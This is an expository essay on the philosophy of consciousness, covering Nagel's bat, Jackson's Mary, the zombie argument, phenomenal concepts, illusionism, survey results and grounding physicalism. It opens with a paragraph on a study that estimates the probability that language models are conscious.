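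*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, 2026) treats the disagreement as one about which level of description matters for consciousness. It sorts theories by the level each takes to be critical, from outward behaviour, through computation and causal structure, to the whole organism and its relation to its surroundings. It counts views that require a particular material as limits on what can realize these levels. As a test case, the team estimated the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness. Their estimates ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which level they assumed to matter and how they read the evidence. They warn that these figures show only how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

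## Arguments that physical facts leave out what experience is like

If people and octopuses can both be in pain, pain may not be any single kind of brain state. It could still be a causal role that different physical states fill. In that case, a complete physical description of Ana, including the causes and effects of all her states, would leave out nothing about her toothache. Some philosophers deny this, arguing that a scientist could know all the physical facts about a creature and still not know what its experiences are like. Their best-known examples are a bat, a scientist who has never seen colours, and a zombie.

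### Nagel's bat

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Thomas Nagel (1974; not the Ernest Nagel who analysed reduction) holds that a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. He assumes that bats are conscious because they are mammals. Most bats find their way by sonar, using the echoes of their rapid, high-pitched shrieks to detect the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of the things around them. No human sense works like this. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but Nagel thinks this shows only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

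His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand fully what an experience is like, one must be able to take up the point of view of the creature that has it.
2. Physical facts do not depend on any such point of view, so creatures with very different senses can understand them equally well.
3. So a description of the physical facts does not convey what an experience is like.

A point of view in this sense belongs to a type of creature, not to one individual. Ana's neighbour can understand her toothache well enough because he has had toothaches. A Martian scientist without eyes could not understand what a flash of lightning looks like, but he could fully understand the lightning itself, because it is an electrical discharge and the look of the flash is only its effect on us. Scientists usually get closer to the real nature of a thing by relying less on how it appears to the human senses.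 Nagel argues that doing this with an experience would take them further from its real nature, because how it appears to the subject is what they set out to understand.

Line 1 may be too strict, because people can partly understand an unfamiliar experience. Some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and Nagel allows that someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. He also proposes an "objective phenomenology", which would describe the structure of experiences to creatures that cannot have them. A person blind from birth can already learn that orange is more like red than like blue. Nagel thinks such descriptions could become much more precise, but he expects them to leave something out.

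Line 2 is true of physical facts as scientists describe them. But if Ana's ache is an event in her brain, she also knows about a physical event by feeling it, and only that way of knowing requires a point of view. Churchland makes an objection of this kind in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*. John may know that aspirin relieves pain without knowing that acetylsalicylic acid does, even though they are the same drug. Nagel answered in correspondence that he meant what people *can* know. On his view, Ana can know her mental states by introspection but could never know her brain states that way. Churchland replies that if the ache is a brain state, she has been introspecting a brain state all along, so Nagel has assumed what he needs to prove.

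Churchland's reply would be decisive if Nagel had claimed to refute physicalism, but Nagel wrote in 1974 that it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false. He thought that nobody yet understood how it could be true, and compared us to a Greek philosopher before Socrates who hears that matter is energy. He also thought we might have evidence for something we don't understand. If somebody locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later, they have good reason to think that the caterpillar became the butterfly, even if they have no idea how.

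### Jackson's Mary

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, found it hard to see how the bat example counted against physicalism, because physicalists make no special claims about how well people can imagine things. He wanted an example in which a weak imagination could not explain the missing knowledge. He first described Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups whose colours look the same to everyone else but as different as yellow and blue to him. Scientists could find out everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what his extra colour looks like. If a surgeon offered to give other people a visual system like Fred's, they would expect to find out.

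Jackson's other example, Mary, makes the same point with ordinary colours. She is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned everything physical there is to know about colour vision, including the causes and effects of every brain state involved. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument like this:

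1. Before she leaves, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since seeing the tomato teaches her something about them.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical story leaves out.

The phrase "about other people" matters because a physicalist can agree that Mary learns about her own first experience of red, which is a new event, and her brain changes when she has it. But she also seems to learn how tomatoes had looked to everyone else all along. Jackson adds that when she leaves the room, she wouldn't say she could have worked this out earlier by reasoning more carefully.

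One can question line 1 by asking what counts as physical. Bertrand Russell held that physics describes only how events are causally related and leaves their intrinsic nature open. If what it is like to see red belongs to the intrinsic nature of certain brain events, then Mary's books omit it, even though they describe the events themselves. Jackson's argument would then show only that physics, as scientists write it down, leaves out part of the truth about matter. But most physicalists would reject this defense, because they think that physics and the sciences built on it do give the whole truth.

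Daniel Dennett thinks it seems obvious that Mary learns something only because people don't really imagine her knowing everything physical. In his version, her captors try to trick her with a blue banana, and she spots the trick at once because she knows what effect each colour should have on her nervous system and notices that the banana has the wrong one. Churchland similarly points out that a skilled musician who reads the name of an unusual chord can imagine how it will sound, and can then pick it out from several others. Mary might in the same way imagine the brain state that tomatoes cause. The comparison is weaker than he thinks, since the musician has heard the individual notes, whereas Mary has seen only black, white and grey. And Dennett's Mary may spot the trick by checking her reactions, which would show that she can name a colour once she sees it, but not that she knew beforehand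 what it would look like.

### What Mary gains

Many physicalists admit that Mary gains something but deny that it is a fact. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis proposed that she gains the ability to recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. Similarly, a physicist who has never ridden a bicycle lacks a skill, however much she knows about balance and friction, but this doesn't show that bicycles have non-physical properties. The proposal explains why no lecture could have told Mary what she was missing and why she is so pleased when she sees the tomato.

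Jackson replies by supposing that Mary heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds while she was in the room. When she sees the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from a single case. Jackson argues that she can't be wondering about her abilities, because they stay the same while she hesitates, so she must be wondering whether she has learned a fact. Lewis could answer that Mary is asking whether other people are in the same kind of state as she is, and that she can already tell from her physical knowledge that they are. Jackson admits he has no proof, only premises he finds highly plausible.

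Lewis's view also has difficulty with very fine shades of colour. While Ana looks at a particular red, she knows exactly what seeing it is like, but an hour later she may be unable to imagine it or tell it from a slightly darker one. Michael Tye uses cases like this to argue that knowing what an experience is like is not just having the abilities Lewis lists.

Churchland accuses Jackson of using "know" in two senses, an objection that does not require Mary's new knowledge to be an ability. When Jackson says that Mary knows everything physical, "know" means something like having mastered the sentences in neuroscience books. When he says that she doesn't know what red is like, he means that her brain lacks a certain non-verbal representation of red. If the word changes meaning between the premises, Jackson's conclusion does not follow. Before she sees red, Mary could be like someone who has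 a detailed map of a city but has never visited it.

Churchland supports the charge that "know" changes its meaning with a parallel. If minds consisted of a non-physical stuff, "ectoplasm", and Mary had learned everything about it from black-and-white lectures, she would still seem to learn something from seeing the tomato. So if Jackson's argument refutes physicalism, a similar argument refutes dualism. Jackson answers that lectures can contain all of physics but not everything about how colours look, so a dualist has no reason to think that Mary got the whole dualist story. This defeats the parallel but doesn't settle whether "know" changes its meaning. Jackson insists that he is talking about *what* Mary knows, not how she knows it, but he and Churchland disagree precisely about whether she comes to know a new thing or an old thing in a new way.

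### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson abandoned the argument in the late 1990s. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he reasons from the causes of Mary's new belief. Seeing the tomato changes her brain, and the change leaves a memory trace that sustains her knowledge of what red is like. He thinks all of these causes are physical. He then applies the rule of thumb that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of those opinions' origins requires. By this rule, what Mary learns shouldn't go beyond the physical facts. A dualist who believes that feelings affect the brain would deny that all the causes are physical, but the younger Jackson could not, because he had held that the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects.

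Jackson still had to explain why nearly everyone thinks that Mary learns a new fact. In *Mind and Illusion*, he blames the way colour vision works. Objects that look red have in common only a complicated set of optical properties, which would normally take a lot of research to discover. Our eyes detect this pattern in an instant, as they detect that something is round, so redness strikes us as a simple feature of an object's surface. Since no physical property of the surface is simple in the right way, we conclude that redness is not physical. Jackson thinks instead that our experience represents a simple property that nothing has, much as a person who believes in fairies represents the world as containing them. He ends by agreeing with Nemirow and Lewis that Mary gains abilities.

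This leaves him with a problem, because people can also believe that a tomato is red with their eyes shut, and that belief doesn't feel like seeing red. He thinks the two differ because of how vision represents things. Vision represents colour, shape and position together, so we can't see a colour without seeing some shape. It also represents them directly, as acting on us from where they are, and it changes our beliefs in its own way. He thinks a state with all these features has the feel "for free". A dualist will ask why a creature couldn't have such a state and feel nothing.

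### Zombies

In 1982 Jackson preferred his own argument to the zombie argument because some people sincerely deny that a physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack consciousness. He mentioned that Robert Kirk, an early defender of the possibility, had come to doubt it. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, traces the argument back to Descartes, who thought that he could conceive of his mind existing without his body. In Chalmers's version, P stands for all the truths of microphysics and Q for some truth about experience, such as that Ana has a toothache:

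1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Chalmers's argument would still work if Ana's duplicate had all her other experiences and lacked only the ache, instead of being a complete zombie. The argument requires such a duplicate only in some possible world, and he thinks the laws of nature rule one out in ours.

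Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, counts something as conceivable only if unlimited reasoning, without any further observations, would not rule it out. It isn't enough that nobody has noticed a mistake. Most people who read that 379 × 263 = 99,687 will see nothing wrong, although the right answer is 99,677.

Dennett and some functionalists deny that zombies are conceivable in this sense, because they think people who claim to imagine one are imagining something less than a duplicate. Ana's zombie lies awake at night, rings the dentist and complains that the ache is worse than last week's. It also has internal states that do everything her beliefs about the ache do. A functionalist will say that this creature is in pain, and that anyone who imagines otherwise has overlooked part of the description. Chalmers answers that the idea of a zombie would be contradictory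 only if "pain" meant something like "state with such-and-such causes and effects", and he thinks it plainly doesn't. Neither side has an argument that should do much to persuade the other, but the burden of proof seems to fall on those who say there is a contradiction, and nobody has produced one that most philosophers accept.

Keith Frankish challenges the step from conceivable to possible with a parallel argument for the opposite conclusion. It also seems conceivable that a purely physical duplicate of Ana has a toothache. Frankish calls such a duplicate an anti-zombie. If anti-zombies are possible, the physical facts are enough for a toothache, including Ana's. Zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible, so either one of them is not really conceivable or conceivability is a poor guide to possibility. Chalmers would say that we have no clear conception of how purely physical facts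 could be enough for a toothache. Even if he is right, critics can ask whether our conception of a zombie is any clearer.

Fewer philosophers dispute line 3. Saul Kripke, whose 1970 lectures revived arguments of this kind, illustrated the idea by imagining God creating the world. If a world could have all our physics but no experience, God had to do more than settle the physics to create experience. The main dissenters think physical facts can ground experiences without guaranteeing them.

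### Why "water is H₂O" does not refute the zombie argument

The discovery that water is H₂O seems to be a simple counterexample to line 2. Kripke argued that "water" names the stuff actually found in our lakes and rivers, whatever that stuff is. It is H₂O, so nothing else could have been water, just as nothing else could have been Ana. But nobody could have known this without chemistry. Before the discovery, people could conceive that water isn't H₂O, and apparently we still can. So something conceivable is impossible, and zombies might be another example.

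Chalmers replies that we should look at what somebody who conceives this has in mind. They imagine a planet whose lakes contain a clear, drinkable liquid with some other structure, which philosophers call XYZ. There is nothing impossible about this planet. The only mistake is to describe it as a place where *water* isn't H₂O, when it is really a place without water. One can therefore ask two questions about any imagined situation:

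- If our own world turned out to be like that, would the sentence be true?
- Given what our world is really like, is the sentence a true description of that other one?

For "water is not H₂O" and the planet with XYZ, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. Chalmers calls a sentence primarily possible if the answer to the first question is yes for some possible world, and secondarily possible if the answer to the second is yes for some possible world. He claims only that whatever is conceivable is primarily possible. The water example is consistent with this claim. So is the example of heat, since there is a possible world in which something other than moving molecules makes things feel hot.

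Physicalism requires that zombies be *secondarily* impossible. To get from primary to secondary possibility, Chalmers uses Kripke's point about pain. Something can look and taste like water without being water, but anything that feels like pain is pain. So nobody can explain away the imagined zombie by saying that it lacks only something that resembles pain. If nothing in it feels like a toothache, it has no toothache, whether we consider its world as actual or as counterfactual.

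The argument still has a gap on the physical side. "Mass" might work as "water" does, and name whatever actually plays a certain role in our world. The world we imagine when we imagine zombies might then contain something else that plays the role of mass. Its inhabitants would behave like us without being exact physical duplicates, so physicalism could still be true. Chalmers allows for this, but it is an odd position for a physicalist, who would have to accept a view close to Russell's, that consciousness depends on a hidden nature of mass and charge that no experiment reveals.

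If experience is necessarily physical, the connection is not like the one between water and H₂O. The physicalist needs there to be a description that contains no contradiction yet fits no possible world, even a mislabelled one. Chalmers thinks there are no clear examples of such a description outside the disputed case.

### Phenomenal concepts

The most popular physicalist answer is that experience is a special case because we think about our own experiences in a special way. When Ana attends to her ache and thinks "this feeling", she is using what philosophers call a phenomenal concept. People normally get such a concept by having the experience. On some accounts, they also use the experience itself, or a copy of it, to think about it, much as one might hold up a colour chip instead of naming the colour. Ana's neurologist thinks about the same event using concepts such as "firing rate".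 No one can get from one kind of concept to the other by reasoning alone, even if both are concepts of the same event.

On this view Mary acquires a new concept of an old fact. She already knew that people who look at tomatoes are in brain state B. Now she can also think of B as "that experience", and it strikes her as news, just as someone who knows every street on a map can still learn which one she is standing in. Zombies are conceivable because we can combine a full physical description with the thought that the feeling is absent, without contradiction. Nagel suggested something like this in a footnote to "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?". We imagine a brain state by imagining seeing it, but we imagine a feeling by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. Because these are different acts, we can always do one without the other, so the brain state and the feeling will seem separable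 even if they are not.

This reply is strong because it lets physicalists accept the premises that people find most compelling, that zombies are conceivable and that Mary cannot work out what red is like. They can then say that both would be true even if physicalism were true, so neither is evidence against it. Robert Schroer also challenges Chalmers's claim that phenomenal concepts have the same reference whichever of the two questions one asks. Chalmers needs this claim to get from primary to secondary possibility.

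In 2007 Chalmers published a general objection to physicalists who appeal to our concepts to explain why we seem to find a gap between physical facts and experience. Let C be whatever the physicalist says about those concepts. If there could conceivably be a physical duplicate of Ana for whom C is false, then C raises the same problem that experience did. If C must be true of every physical duplicate, then it is true of Ana's zombie. But Chalmers thinks that Ana knows what a toothache is like and her zombie doesn't. If so, C doesn't explain her knowledge, because C is true of her zombie too.

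Physicalists have answered both halves of this argument. Katalin Balog argues that an account of phenomenal concepts may mention experiences, since experiences are physical if physicalism is true, whether or not anybody can deduce them from physics. Others say that Ana's zombie, if one were possible, would be in the same position as Ana, except that it would be wrong where she is right. Both answers seem consistent, and they show that a physicalist can explain why the connection between brain and feeling would look accidental even if it weren't. But they give someone who isn't already a physicalist no reason to think it isn't accidental, and neither explains why B feels like this and not like something else. Schaffer tries to address this explanatory gap by appealing to grounding.

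Some physicalists object to the reply for a different reason. In his later work, Jackson compares pain with the temperature of a gas. If physicists had not already understood temperature as whatever makes gases feel hot, expand and so on, they could just as well have concluded that gases have energetic molecules and no temperature. Similarly, Jackson thinks that if nothing in our concept of pain connects it with what brains do, a physicalist has no more reason to say that pain is a brain state than to say that the brain state exists and pain does not.

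### Illusionism

Illusionists accept something like the last option. They think that Ana has a toothache, that it makes her miserable, and that she should see a dentist. But they deny that her ache has phenomenal character, if that means a private felt quality beyond what the ache does and how she represents it to herself. Dennett defended this view for decades, and Frankish named it illusionism in 2016. On their account, introspection gives the brain a simplified and misleading picture of its own workings. Ana's brain represents certain complicated events as an indescribable throbbing quality, and she takes this representation to be accurate.

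Illusionists deny that felt qualities exist, so instead of explaining how brain activity produces them, they have to explain why people are so sure they exist. Chalmers calls this the meta-problem of consciousness and agrees that it is a good question for scientists, because saying "there is something it is like" is behaviour like any other.

Their best argument resembles Jackson's reason for abandoning his Mary argument. Suppose that neuroscientists one day explain, step by step, why Ana says and believes that her ache has a quality no physical description could capture, and they do so without appealing to such a quality. She would then have believed in it whether or not it existed. People usually stop trusting a belief when they learn this about it. If a man learns that noisy pipes would have made him hear footsteps in the attic even in an empty house, the footsteps no longer give him a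 reason to believe there is a burglar.

The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion of pain would still hurt. A stick in water may look bent without being bent, but there seems to be no such difference between seeming to hurt and hurting. Illusionists reply that "seeming" can just mean that a person's brain represents them as being in a state with a certain quality, and that this representation can be false. Their critics say that this misses the objection, because the seeming they had in mind was itself a feeling. The disagreement is then about whether people know their own pain so directly that no explanation of their beliefs could give them a reason to doubt it. If they do, illusionism is false. If introspection is only another way in which the brain gathers information, it could be wrong about pain too.

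Chalmers treats the difference between eliminativist and functionalist physicalists as largely about words. Both think there is nothing to explain beyond what brains do. Functionalists call some of that "consciousness", whereas eliminativists keep the word for something extra and say that it doesn't exist.

### Nagel's missing concept

Almost thirty years after "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Nagel (2002) returned to the question in *The Psychophysical Nexus*. He agrees with Chalmers that felt qualities are real and that our idea of a zombie contains no hidden contradiction, but he thinks zombies are impossible. In his view, minds depend on brains so thoroughly and in such detail that the dependence is probably necessary, and he suspects that our concepts are too limited for us to see why.

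Nagel argues that scientific understanding has changed what people can conceive before. People have always known that a fire goes out in a small airtight space, but with only the everyday concepts of fire and air, one could easily imagine it burning on. Anyone who understands that fire is rapid oxidation, which uses up the oxygen it needs, can no longer conceive of this. Similarly, before anyone knew that sound was a wave, it would have made little sense to say that a sound had microscopic parts. But the old concept of sound left that possibility open, whereas the concept of a number rules out the number 379 having parents. Nagel thinks that our concept of pain similarly leaves open how pain relates to the brain.

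He also explains why imagination would mislead us here. Suppose he is smoking a cigar and thinks, "I can conceive of this taste existing while my brain is in a different state." To imagine the taste, he has to put himself in a state like tasting it. If the taste and the brain state are necessarily connected, doing so also puts his brain into the corresponding state, without his noticing. His thought experiment would have the same result whether or not the connection was necessary, so it is no evidence either way.

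Nagel thinks we lack a concept of a third thing, X, whose nature would entail that it is both a sensation and a brain state. Joining the two old concepts would not show that sensations and brain states must go together, just as putting bread and ham in a sandwich doesn't make it impossible to have bread without ham. The new concept would have to belong to a theory that predicted new connections between brains and experience, as the atomic theory of matter predicted much more than it was introduced to explain. He guesses that X might have parts that are themselves both mental and physical. His evidence is that when surgeons cut the connections between the two halves of a patient's brain, each half seems able to support a mind of its own. He doesn't call the view physicalism, because he thinks a purely physical description would still be incomplete.

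Nagel's proposal answers the zombie argument quite well. It gives reason to suspect that zombies are conceivable only to people with our present concepts, and that ideal reasoners with better ones would find a contradiction. Chalmers would agree that new concepts might reveal one if they went beyond physics as we know it, which describes only the structure of things and what they do. Nagel's claim that mind and brain are necessarily connected has less support. He infers it from the close dependence of mind on brain, which the property dualist's laws would predict equally well. He says that an unexplained connection is a sign that we are missing something fundamental. A dualist can reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and may stop at those laws.

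### What philosophers believe

David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and, most recently, in 2020. The 2009 survey had 931 respondents from 99 leading departments, and the 2020 survey had 1,785 from a wider group. The figures below are percentages of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each view.

| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism | 56.5 | 51.9 |
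| | Non-physicalism | 27.1 | 32.1 |
| Zombies | Inconceivable | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| | Conceivable but not possible | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| | Possible | 23.3 | 24.4 |

The remaining respondents were undecided, rejected the question or gave some other answer. Support for physicalism seems to have fallen somewhat, though part of the change may be due to the wider group of people surveyed. Opinion about zombies barely changed. The most common answer was that they are conceivable but impossible, a view that appeals to phenomenal concepts are meant to defend and that Nagel also holds.

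In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 62% of respondents thought there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processes come with experience at all, and about 30% thought there isn't. So many physicalists must accept that the problem is real. Asked about theories of consciousness, 33% chose functionalism, 22% dualism, 13% the identity theory, 7.5% panpsychism (the view that experience is present throughout nature) and 4.5% eliminativism, the option closest to illusionism.

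## Whether grounding can explain why brain states are accompanied by feelings

Physicalists who think that zombies are conceivable but impossible need to explain why they are impossible. One answer is that pain is identical to B, the brain activity that goes with it in people, so nothing can have B without feeling pain. But many philosophers can't believe that a feeling and a pattern of neural firing are the same thing, and some of them have turned to grounding, the non-causal relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. On their view, pain is distinct from B, but a person feels pain because B is occurring in her brain.

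### Levine's explanatory gap

Chemists can explain why water boils at 100°C at sea level. Molecules of H₂O attract one another strongly, and they don't move fast enough to form bubbles of vapour against the pressure of the air until the water reaches about that temperature. Hydrogen sulphide has molecules of a similar shape, but they attract one another more weakly, so it boils at about −60°C. Someone who knows all this has nothing left to ask about why a liquid made of H₂O boils at the temperature it does.

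In 1983 Joseph Levine argued that "pain is B" does not work in the same way. The identity could explain why Ana winces, sleeps badly and rings the dentist, because B causes all of these. But it seems to leave open why B hurts rather than tickles or feels like nothing. Levine called this the explanatory gap.

Some identity theorists, including Michael Tye and David Papineau, reply that there is nothing to explain. Papineau compares the identity of pain and brain activity with that of Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. Once people accept that they are the same man, they don't ask why he is himself. Sassarini, in *No Ground to Bridge the Gap*, reports Levine's answer that identities between feelings and brain states are unusually "gappy", because even someone with all the relevant facts can still sensibly ask how pain could just be a particular brain state. For many years Levine thought this showed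 only a limit to our understanding, but by 2014 he thought the best explanation was that physicalism is false.

### What grounding physicalism adds

Grounding physicalists hold that physical facts fully ground the facts about consciousness. The chain may pass through chemistry and biology, but it needs nothing nonphysical at the fundamental level. In *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Zach Blaesi describes what makes the view attractive. It allows for multiple realizability, since one physical state could ground Ana's pain while something quite different grounds an octopus's. It also explains why the mental supervenes on the physical, which Kim thought nobody should take on faith. And its supporters can agree with dualists that there is nothing more to the nature of pain than how it feels.

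The view doesn't specify which physical facts ground feelings. Schaffer, its best-known defender, favours a form of functionalism. He says that being in a state with the right causal role grounds being in pain, whereas ordinary functionalists say the two are the same.

### Schaffer's argument that there are gaps everywhere

Schaffer agrees that reasoning alone can't show why B should hurt, but he denies that this makes consciousness special. He thinks reasoning alone can't show why atoms should make up a molecule either. His argument starts from the idea that every explanation has three parts.

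| Kind of explanation | Source | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A rock hits a window | Laws of nature | The window breaks |
| Logical | Premises | Rules of inference | A conclusion |
| Metaphysical | Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, bonded together | Principles of composition | A water molecule |

There is a gap if the link is opaque, meaning that one can conceive of the source without the result and find no contradiction.

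In the last row, the bonded atoms are not obviously the same thing as the molecule, since they are three things and it is one. Metaphysicians disagree about when several things compose a further thing. Universalists say they always do, so that Ana's left shoe and the Moon make up a single scattered object. Nihilists say they never do, and that there are only particles arranged in various ways. Peter van Inwagen thinks things compose something only when their activities amount to a life, in which case there are cats but no molecules. All these theories seem to be consistent, and observation can't decide between them, since a perfect film of every particle in a glass of water would be the same whether or not the particles composed anything. It is therefore conceivable that the atoms exist and the molecule doesn't.

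Even if the atoms do compose something, Schaffer remarks that, for all the basic theory of parts and wholes implies, it could be a cabbage. Calculating the molecule's mass as 1 + 1 + 16 = 18 atomic units assumes that masses add up, which isn't a truth of logic or even exactly true. According to relativity, a water molecule is lighter than its separated atoms, though by less than one part in a billion. One could also hold, without contradiction, that composite objects exist but have no mass, location or effects. Schaffer calls this view zeroism. He doesn't find it at all plausible, but says that only a substantive principle about wholes and parts rules it out.

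He extends the argument to every step from more basic to less basic things in nature. It is always conceivable that only the fundamental things exist, so there is always a gap. Some principle has to bridge it, and then the explanation works. He gives a toy example in which three nerve fibres can each fire with a strength from 0 to 5. The principle is that the intensity of the pain is the sum of the three strengths, so strengths of 1, 1 and 5 produce a pain of 7 out of a possible 15. Reasoning alone would have revealed neither this principle nor the one about masses.

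Schaffer argues that the reasoning behind the zombie argument would also refute physicalism about life. We can conceive of a physical duplicate of our world that contains only particles, and so has no organisms and no life. If whatever is conceivable is possible, physicalism about life is false, which hardly anyone now believes. Schaffer concludes that the zombie world and the lifeless world are both conceivable but metaphysically impossible, because by a metaphysically possible world he means one with the same grounding principles as ours. He says something similar about Mary. She can't deduce from her books about physics and neurons what red looks like to other people, but she can't deduce that there are societies either, since for all she can deduce from them, the world might contain nothing above the level of neurons.

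He is trying to remove an objection to physicalism, not to show that it is true. He finds it plausible on other grounds.

### Replies that a special gap remains

Rabin (2019), in *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?*, grants that someone who knew the position of every particle might be unable to deduce that there are koalas. But she could deduce that there are particles arranged koala-wise, which is what a nihilist about composite objects means by agreeing that there is a koala in the tree. It isn't conceivable that the particles could be exactly where they are without being arranged koala-wise. But she couldn't deduce that any particles were arranged "consciousness-wise", and this remaining gap is enough to restart the zombie argument, which has no parallel for koalas.

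A defender of Schaffer can ask what "arranged consciousness-wise" means. The physical facts settle whether matter is arranged that way if the phrase means that the body moves and talks as a conscious person's does, but not if it means that a feeling goes with the arrangement. The comparison with koalas is still uneven. We can work out a good deal about which arrangements would count as a koala from our concept of one, since a koala has fur, claws and a digestive system that can cope with eucalyptus leaves, but we can learn nothing about neurons from our concept of an ache.

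Sassarini similarly distinguishes the question of whether something exists in the ordinary sense from the question of whether it "really" exists. Metaphysicians who argue about whether there are "really" molecules agree about everything else concerning water, including why it boils. In the same way, an illusionist and a believer in felt qualities may disagree about whether such qualities "really" exist and still agree that people are in pain in the ordinary sense. She thinks grounding principles could at best answer the question of what "really" exists. In the toy example, we can use the principle to work out how much three fibres hurt if firing hurts at all, but not why it does, and a dualist could accept the same sum as a law of nature.

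Damian Aleksiev allows that there may be gaps everywhere but argues that some are deeper than others. He judges a gap's depth by how much a full understanding of a thing would reveal about what grounds it. Someone who fully understood what a water molecule is would know about its atoms and bonds, since they are part of what it is. Someone who fully understood what an ache is would know that it hurts, but this would tell them nothing about the structure of the brain. So the atoms explain much of what the molecule is, whereas the explanation of the ache depends almost entirely on the principle linking it to the brain.

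Aleksiev's test assumes that having an ache can reveal its whole nature, which physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts deny. Aleksiev accepts that Schaffer could deny this too, but points out that Schaffer would then need a special account of how we think about feelings, as other physicalists do. Schaffer has already gone some way towards one by saying that Mary lacks concepts as well as principles. The replies make it hard to believe that the gap between B and the ache is just like the gap between atoms and molecules, though they don't show that physicalism is false.

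### What grounds the grounding facts

If brain state B grounds Ana's ache, what grounds the fact that it does? Shamik Dasgupta raised this question in 2014. If nothing grounds that fact, it is fundamental, and it is partly about an ache. On a common view, anything that figures in a fundamental fact is itself fundamental, so aches would be fundamental, which physicalists deny.

Karen Bennett and Louis deRosset answer that B grounds both the ache and the fact that B grounds the ache. Dasgupta finds this unsatisfying, and gives the example of the set whose only member is Socrates. Repeating that Socrates exists doesn't explain why the set should exist because he does. A better explanation is that it is part of the nature of a set to exist if its members do.

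Dasgupta suggests the same kind of answer for pain. B grounds Ana's ache partly because of what pain is, since it is essential to pain that anyone with B is in pain in virtue of having it. He holds that nothing grounds this fact about the essence of pain, and that nothing needs to. He calls such facts "autonomous", meaning they are not the kind of fact that has a ground, much as a definition is not the kind of statement that has a proof. A physicalist can then allow some ungrounded facts about pain, provided they concern only what pain is.

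Schaffer prefers to leave essences out of the explanation. He thinks a grounding principle is not one of the grounds, just as a law of nature is not an additional cause. He supports this with Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and the Tortoise. Whenever Achilles tries to draw a conclusion, the Tortoise makes him add the rule he used as a premise. The longer list of premises then needs a new rule, so Achilles never reaches his conclusion. On Schaffer's view, the ultimate grounds are all physical, and the principles that mention pain only link those grounds to their results.

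The two answers have different drawbacks. Schaffer has to accept basic principles that mention aches, and one can fairly ask how a world with such principles is wholly physical. He replies that the physical is "enough" in the sense that it can ground everything else. Dasgupta avoids this question, but his answer works only if the nature of pain involves something like B.

### Blaesi's dilemma

Blaesi argues that that claim is very hard to defend. If B grounds Ana's ache, it would presumably ground an ache in anyone, and this pattern needs an explanation. The nature of B doesn't seem to provide one. Rosen imagines a neuroscientist who has never felt pain and knows nothing about it, but knows everything about how certain nerve fibres work. She doesn't seem to misunderstand what it is for the fibres to fire. So if anything explains the pattern, it is the nature of pain. But however closely people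 attend to the pain of a stubbed toe, they find nothing in it that points to one kind of neural activity over another.

Identity theorists can say that the link between a brain state and a feeling needs no explanation, because the two are the same thing. Grounding physicalists can't say this, because they hold that the two are distinct. Their remaining hope is that scientists will discover what pain is. Blaesi's model for such a discovery is jade. Once chemists had found that to be jade is to be either jadeite or nephrite, it was clear why being jadeite makes a stone jade. But this discovery was a full account of jade in chemical terms, and a similar discovery about pain would be a reduction. Grounding physicalists must therefore either leave the link unexplained or supply the reductive account that their view was supposed to make unnecessary.

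The stubbed toe is weaker evidence than it looks. Pautz (2020), in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, observes that people can know what water is in the everyday sense without knowing that it depends on H₂O. Similarly, pain could by its nature depend on B even if nobody could tell this by feeling it. This answers the objection but gives no positive reason to think that pain has such a nature, since the evidence is still only that pain and B occur together.

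Schaffer can accept the first horn of the dilemma, since he admits that there is a gap and says that a basic principle bridges it. Blaesi replies that such principles are "metaphysical danglers", likening them to the "nomological danglers" that Feigl disliked in dualism and that Schaffer's view was meant to improve on.

### Pautz's comparison with identity and with dualism

Chalmers wrote that physicists hope to find laws simple enough to fit on a T-shirt. Pautz uses this as a test, which the identity theory passes and dualism fails because of its extra laws for feelings. He borrows Lewis's example of a picture made of black and white pixels. If some of the pixels form a face, we don't need a law that pixels arranged this way produce a face, since the face is nothing but the pixels.

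A grounding physicalist says that feelings are distinct from brain states, and so needs something to connect them. Here is one such principle beside its dualist counterpart, where R is the firing rate in the part of the cortex that registers touch and pain, and f is some mathematical function:

- Grounding physicalism: if someone's cortex fires at rate R, this *grounds* her feeling pain of intensity f(R).
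- Dualism: if someone's cortex fires at rate R, this *determines by a law of nature* that she feels pain of intensity f(R).

Grounding and dualism both need one principle linking brain states to experiences of smell, another for colours, and so on. Their lists of principles are equally long, so Pautz concludes that simplicity gives no reason to prefer grounding to dualism. Appealing to essences doesn't shorten the list. Saying that the principles are knowable by reason alone doesn't help either, because a theory's simplicity depends on its claims about the world, not on how anyone could know them.

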